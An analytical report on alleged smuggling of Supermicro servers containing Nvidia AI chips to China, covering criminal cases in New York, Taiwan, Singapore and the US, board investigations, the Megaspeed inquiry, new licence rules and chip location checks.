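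If these allegations are true, the compliance team was deceived, but it was also too easy to influence. An executive who wants a sale should not be able to help choose the auditor who checks the customer. It is especially troubling that Supermicro quickly lifted the April 2025 pause at about the same time as the alleged $510 million diversion.

Calling Supermicro a "victim" also leaves out that Company-1 paid it for the servers. Prosecutors say the defendants acted "to drive sales and generate revenues". Liaw stood to gain from higher sales along with other shareholders, since he owned 2.6% of the company, according to *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026).

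Under US law, a company can be liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work if they meant, at least in part, to benefit the company, even when they broke its rules. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, but even if Liaw and Chang deceived their colleagues, that would not by itself rule out a charge.

Liang went further on an earnings call in May, saying that nobody at the company "other than those named in the DOJ indictment, was involved". He may turn out to be right, but he was the chief executive of the company under investigation, and the board's investigators had not yet reported.

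### The board's investigation

Supermicro's independent directors hired the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, which brought in AlixPartners, a consultancy with forensic accountants. Directors Scott Angel and Tally Liu led the work. Angel had joined the board in 2025 after nearly four decades at the accounting firm Deloitte, and Liu chaired the audit committee. (The company confirmed to Fortune that Liu is not related to Liang's wife, Sara Liu.) Supermicro said in April that the two directors would report to the other four independent directors and work closely with BDO, the company's auditor.

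This was a better arrangement than the one-member committee of 2024, because Angel had no part in the board's earlier decisions about Liaw and the two directors could challenge each other. Rybicki, a lawyer, told Fortune (2026) that the worst outcome for Supermicro would be an investigation that the Justice Department did not trust, and that compliance failures this serious can be "fatal for a company".

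The investigation ended on 20 August 2026. Supermicro (2026) said the investigators had found no evidence that any "current member of senior management" knew of the alleged scheme or of any actual diversion. This finding is useful about Liang because investigators hired by the board can search company email and question executives. But they cannot force outsiders such as Company-1 or the brokers to hand over messages, and the defendants allegedly used encrypted apps.

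The finding also covers only "current" senior executives. That excludes Liaw and Chang, who had both left by August, along with any other executive who had gone by then and all managers below the senior level. The company spoke only of what executives knew, which leaves open whether any of them had suspicions and chose not to pursue them.

Supermicro also said the investigators had not found that it "directly sold" controlled products to buyers or places it knew to be restricted. That could be true even if prosecutors proved every allegation against Liaw, because the direct buyer alleged in the indictment was a company in Southeast Asia that posed as the end user. The finding that Supermicro's accounts were still reliable is also weak evidence about its exports, because a sale can be recorded correctly even if the goods are later diverted illegally.

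The team reviewed the transactions in the indictment and those of "a selection of other customers who bought restricted products". The company did not say how many customers the team selected, how it chose them or how much they had bought. A clean result would be fairly reassuring if the team picked the riskiest customers, but if it picked a handful at random, it could easily have missed another buyer like Company-1, just as the 2024 committee missed the alleged scheme.

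Supermicro also said in the announcement that it had disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development, and had dismissed some of them, for failing to follow company policies or its code of conduct. It did not say how many, or what they had done. Their violations may have had nothing to do with Company-1. But Liaw ran business development, and the dismissals resulted from an investigation into his alleged scheme, so Liang's assurance in May at least looks premature.

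Supermicro said its compliance staff had "acted in good faith, with the support of management". This is hard to reconcile with the allegation about a friendly auditor, unless the auditor was not on the compliance staff or was friendly without being dishonest. Supermicro declined to comment beyond its press release, which did not name Liaw or mention the grand jury subpoena. Mark Newman, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told Gerut, "They basically said, 'nothing to see here.'"

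### Changes to the compliance programme

Within days of the indictment, Supermicro promoted DeAnna Luna to acting chief compliance officer. In December 2024, after the earlier review, the company had promised to hire someone for that post. By April she was reporting to the general counsel, Yitai Hu, who began a separate internal review of the company's export compliance programme. Hu was to report the findings directly to the independent directors.

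In August the board adopted all the further changes its investigators had recommended. Supermicro said it had already made some of them because of Hu's review, and that the independent directors would oversee the rest.

Putting compliance under the company's top lawyer should make it easier for staff to resist pressure from sales executives. But Supermicro already had audits and shipment holds in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors say the defendants got around both. So the most important changes are to who can lift a hold, who chooses the auditors, and how the auditors check that a server is real and in use. Supermicro's August announcement did not say what the board had decided on any of these.

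## Where else have Supermicro's servers appeared in smuggling inquiries?

Prosecutors in Taiwan and Singapore have brought two more cases involving Supermicro's servers. Prosecutors in New York are reportedly looking at businesses linked to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. None of these prosecutors has charged Supermicro. It is unclear whether two other US cases involve its hardware, because prosecutors have not named the manufacturer.

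### Taiwan

The Taiwanese case is probably the most damaging to Supermicro after Liaw's, because it also involves the company's own staff. Investigators went to Supermicro's offices in Taiwan around the end of June 2026. A court in Keelung then ordered the detention of two Supermicro employees and released two others on bail, according to *Taiwan detains super micro workers in China smuggling probe* (2026). The authorities also detained a manager at Albatron Technology, a Supermicro distributor. Supermicro put all four employees on leave. It denied being raided and said it had been helping the investigators for several months and was not their target.

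On 24 August, Keelung prosecutors charged nine people in connection with 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) identified the servers as Supermicro's but counted eight defendants. Two of the accused had worked for Supermicro and one for Nvidia.

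Prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and then Hong Kong. The other 56 never left Taiwan. The defendants allegedly set up fake websites and a company in Japan. Prosecutors say that company staff have to visit any customer who buys more than eight such servers, and that the defendants used forged inspection records to get around this rule.

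Prosecutors called the Nvidia manager, surnamed Chang, the "key figure" because he authorised the release of the chips. (He is not the Steven Chang of the Liaw case, who worked for Supermicro.) They want the maximum five-year sentence for him and three others.

Supermicro says its cooperation led to the arrests of its two former employees, which, if true, reflects well on its compliance staff. But Nvidia only released the B300 in 2025, so the alleged exports took place after those staff had become worried about Company-1 in 2024. The alleged method is also troubling, because forging an inspection record removes the need to fill a warehouse with dummies to fool an inspector, as the defendants in the Liaw case allegedly did.

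### Singapore

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its prosecutors have charged people with lying to suppliers. They allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 executives of the Aperia Group, a local business, falsely told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that one of the group's companies would be the end user of the servers it ordered. Early investigations found that servers from Dell and Supermicro went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia, as Chua (2026) reported in *Nvidia chips case*.

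The accused include Aperia's chief executive, its finance chief and its head of sales. Another defendant, Li Ming, controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. He allegedly deceived Supermicro twice in November 2023 by posing as an employee of that company and saying it would keep the servers and lease them out. It is unclear how closely Supermicro checked the company or whether the sales went through.

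On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, in connection with 917 servers that two companies linked to him had bought from Aperia, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). That brought the total to five people and six companies. It is not clear how many of the 917 were Supermicro's, or what they were worth. Police have seized about S$1 million and blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million. The first four defendants had not entered pleas by July, according to *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud and money laundering charges* (2026).

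This case fits Supermicro's description of itself as a victim better than the Liaw case does. The charges depend on the suppliers having been deceived, and prosecutors say the same people deceived Dell and Asus too.

### Two US cases with no named manufacturer

On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns EarthMade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui and others sent servers through Malaysia and Singapore, using false documents about the servers' destination. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) gives the value of the servers but does not name their manufacturer.

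Two shipping companies in Malaysia paid EarthMade more than $176 million in ten months, according to the indictment. In one deal, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them sent to Kuala Lumpur. An associate later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer in China. Lui faces up to 20 years in prison on each of two conspiracy charges and up to 10 for smuggling.

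EarthMade's website offers many Supermicro-based servers and one Dell server, as Kovar (2026) noted in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*. Supermicro is therefore a reasonable guess for the maker of the servers in the case, but a reseller's catalogue doesn't show which machines the company shipped two years earlier.

In the Atlanta case, prosecutors charged three men in March 2026 with trying to buy servers for China through companies in Thailand. They describe the supplier only as "a California-based computer hardware company". According to The Washington Times (2026), one of the three ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, signed a certificate stating the servers were not going to China, and paid more than $20 million towards the order. The sale fell through when a further review could not verify the Thai buyer. A second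 attempt in 2024, for 500 servers, also failed.

While the supplier is unknown, this case isn't evidence for or against Supermicro. It shows that a seller can catch this kind of scheme with ordinary checks, even after $20 million has been paid.

### Megaspeed

Singapore's police and customs began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025, on suspicion of false declarations about server purchases. Companies under investigation had bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere. To find out, they asked for information about Supermicro.

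Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complained in a statement of 12 November, *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), that Supermicro had "provided limited cooperation". Singapore first raised the matter with US authorities on 7 July 2025 and asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help several more times from September 2025. It said it had still received little help.

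Supermicro answered the next day, telling Gerut that "Megaspeed is not, and has never been, a Supermicro customer" (*Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang's friend, says Megaspeed was 'never' its customer*, 2026). That may well be true, but it doesn't contradict the ministry, which did not say that Megaspeed had bought from Supermicro. A company can buy Supermicro servers from a distributor or another customer.

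Supermicro also disputed the complaint about cooperation, but in careful terms. It said it had "fully cooperated" with US and Taiwanese officials, while with Singapore it had been "voluntarily providing information and engaging with all requests". A company can engage with a request without handing over everything the police asked for. Supermicro may have had good legal reasons to hold back, since it was dealing with US investigators at the same time. Singapore was under pressure in November to show that it had not been lax, but if it raised the problem 16 months earlier, as it says, it did not invent the complaint in response to that pressure.

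Prosecutors in Manhattan, whose office also charged Liaw, are reportedly examining whether businesses linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, helped smuggle Supermicro hardware with Nvidia chips into China. Singapore found too little evidence to charge Huang over the declarations, but gave her a stern warning for knowingly giving police inaccurate information. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November, accusing it of diverting chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

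Supermicro is not publicly known to be a target of the Manhattan inquiry. US prosecutors use "target" for someone they have substantial evidence against and are likely to charge. The inquiry, as Gerut describes it, concerns people who may have moved Supermicro's hardware, so the company could turn out to be a witness, a target or neither.

Willy Sun, the broker who pleaded guilty in the Liaw case, may also help the Manhattan prosecutors. His plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if they ask, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). There is no public sign that he knows anything about Megaspeed.

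Duprey (2026) calculated in *Super Micro Gets Swept Up in Spreading Nvidia Scandal* that Supermicro's shares fell about 6% in a week and 23% in a month, to just under $27. Gerut put the week's fall at nearly 4%. Nvidia's shares dropped almost 13% that week by Duprey's figures, so investors seem to have seen the matter mainly as Nvidia's problem. Most of Supermicro's fall over the month came before that week.

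### Nvidia's investigation of its former sales chief

On 4 December 2026 Nvidia told the SEC that it would be late with its report for the quarter to 25 October. It had found material weaknesses in its internal controls, and said senior managers had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top". Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* that the company planned to file within the five-day extension the rules allow. Nvidia said that its past accounts were not misstated, but that investors should no longer rely on its earlier assurances about its controls, or on those of its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers.

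Nvidia's board is investigating a relationship between Ajay "Jay" Puri, who ran its worldwide sales until he announced his retirement in June, and "a former sales leader at Super Micro Computer". *Nvidia is probing ex-sales chief for relationship with Super Micro exec* (Gerut, 2026) identified this person as Cenly Chen, who left Supermicro in April after more than 18 years. Nvidia's rules required Puri to disclose the relationship, and the company said he had not. Staff who received hotline reports about Puri also failed to pass them to the right people.

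The conflict of interest is serious because Supermicro depends heavily on Nvidia's GPUs, which are often scarce. A head of sales at Nvidia might be able to help one server maker get chips ahead of Dell or Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Supermicro replied that Chen did not manage its overall relationship with Nvidia, buy its GPUs or decide which customers got them. That reply covers Chen's powers at Supermicro but not what Puri could do at Nvidia, which matters more. So far there is no public evidence that he favoured Supermicro.

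Nvidia is also checking whether anyone broke export rules and re-examining "certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan". It did not say whose servers the products were for. Taiwanese prosecutors have charged a former Nvidia manager over Supermicro servers, so the shipments in that case are obvious candidates for review.

### Does Supermicro stand out?

Other manufacturers' servers have also reached China or nearly done so. In April 2024 Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese tender documents and found that ten institutions had obtained restricted Nvidia chips in servers made by Supermicro, Dell and Taiwan's Gigabyte. Little-known Chinese resellers had sold them. Nvidia said the products had been widely available before the restrictions, so the tenders do not prove that anyone, including the manufacturers, smuggled them.

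The criminal cases are a better comparison:

| Case | Hardware | Manufacturer's own staff among the accused? |
|---|---|---|
| New York (Liaw) | Supermicro servers | Yes, a co-founder and a Taiwan manager |
| Taiwan | Supermicro servers | Yes, two former employees |
| Singapore | Dell, Supermicro and Asus servers | No |
| Tampa | Nvidia GPUs and Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers | No |
| Houston | Nvidia GPUs | No |
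| Los Angeles (Lui) | Servers, manufacturer not named | No |
| Atlanta | Servers, supplier not named | No |

In the Tampa case, prosecutors say a property company that had completed no property deals posed as the buyer. In the Houston case, they say warehouse workers replaced Nvidia's markings on the goods with labels for a nonexistent brand, "SANDKYAN".

Supermicro's appearance in the Singapore case is roughly what one would expect for a company of its size. It sells many AI servers, and thousands of customers buy them through resellers, which is where a smuggler would go. Testing this properly would mean comparing its share of diverted servers with its share of the reseller market, which excludes the giant cloud companies that order directly, but neither figure is public.

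Market share is a much weaker explanation for the last column of the table. Of the server makers in these cases, only Supermicro has had its own people charged, in two separate schemes. Two cases are not many, and the scrutiny that followed Liaw's arrest may have made the second easier to find. Even so, if Supermicro had only been unlucky in its customers, it would be unlikely to have four current or former staff among the accused.

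### Licences for five more countries

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences, unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. The requirement is aimed at the gap in the rules that most of these schemes allegedly relied on. Aperia's orders and Lui's shipments to Kuala Lumpur went to places where an ordinary sale needed no licence.

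The first objection is that smugglers can change routes. Eight of the servers in the Taiwanese case went through Japan, which is not on the new list, and 16 went straight to China, though exports there already needed a licence. Licensing officers will also see much the same paperwork as the sellers did, so a forged end-user certificate that can fool a compliance team may fool them too.

The exemption for American buyers puts local cloud companies in the five countries at a disadvantage to US ones. It could also leave a gap, since Lui's company was in California, but that depends on whether officials look at the company that orders the servers or the one that receives them.

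Honest buyers in Southeast Asia will also have to wait for approval. Singapore is working with Washington on a way to make the US controls easier to enforce, according to The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026). This cooperation could matter more than the licences, because the two countries' investigators seem to have got little help from each other over Supermicro.

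### Checking where the chips are

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that diversion was hard to control because it probably came from the company's "customer's customer's customer". One way to address this is to have chips transmit their rough location. The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, proposed requiring some form of location check on export-controlled chips.

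The simplest method uses the speed of light. A trusted computer in Singapore sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip to a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and can't be in China. A dummy server with a real server's label could not answer, so this would have been a far better test than counting boxes in Company-1's warehouse.

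Officials using this method would still have to visit some sites, because a slow reply may only mean a bad connection, and an owner can unplug a machine from the internet for legitimate security reasons. Near the Chinese border, a difference of a few milliseconds would not show which side a chip was on.

Nvidia has argued against building remote controls into its chips, saying hackers could exploit them. A timing check doesn't require the power to switch a chip off, but foreign customers may not trust that distinction, and some might buy Chinese chips instead. The check also wouldn't stop a Chinese company from renting servers that stay in Malaysia.
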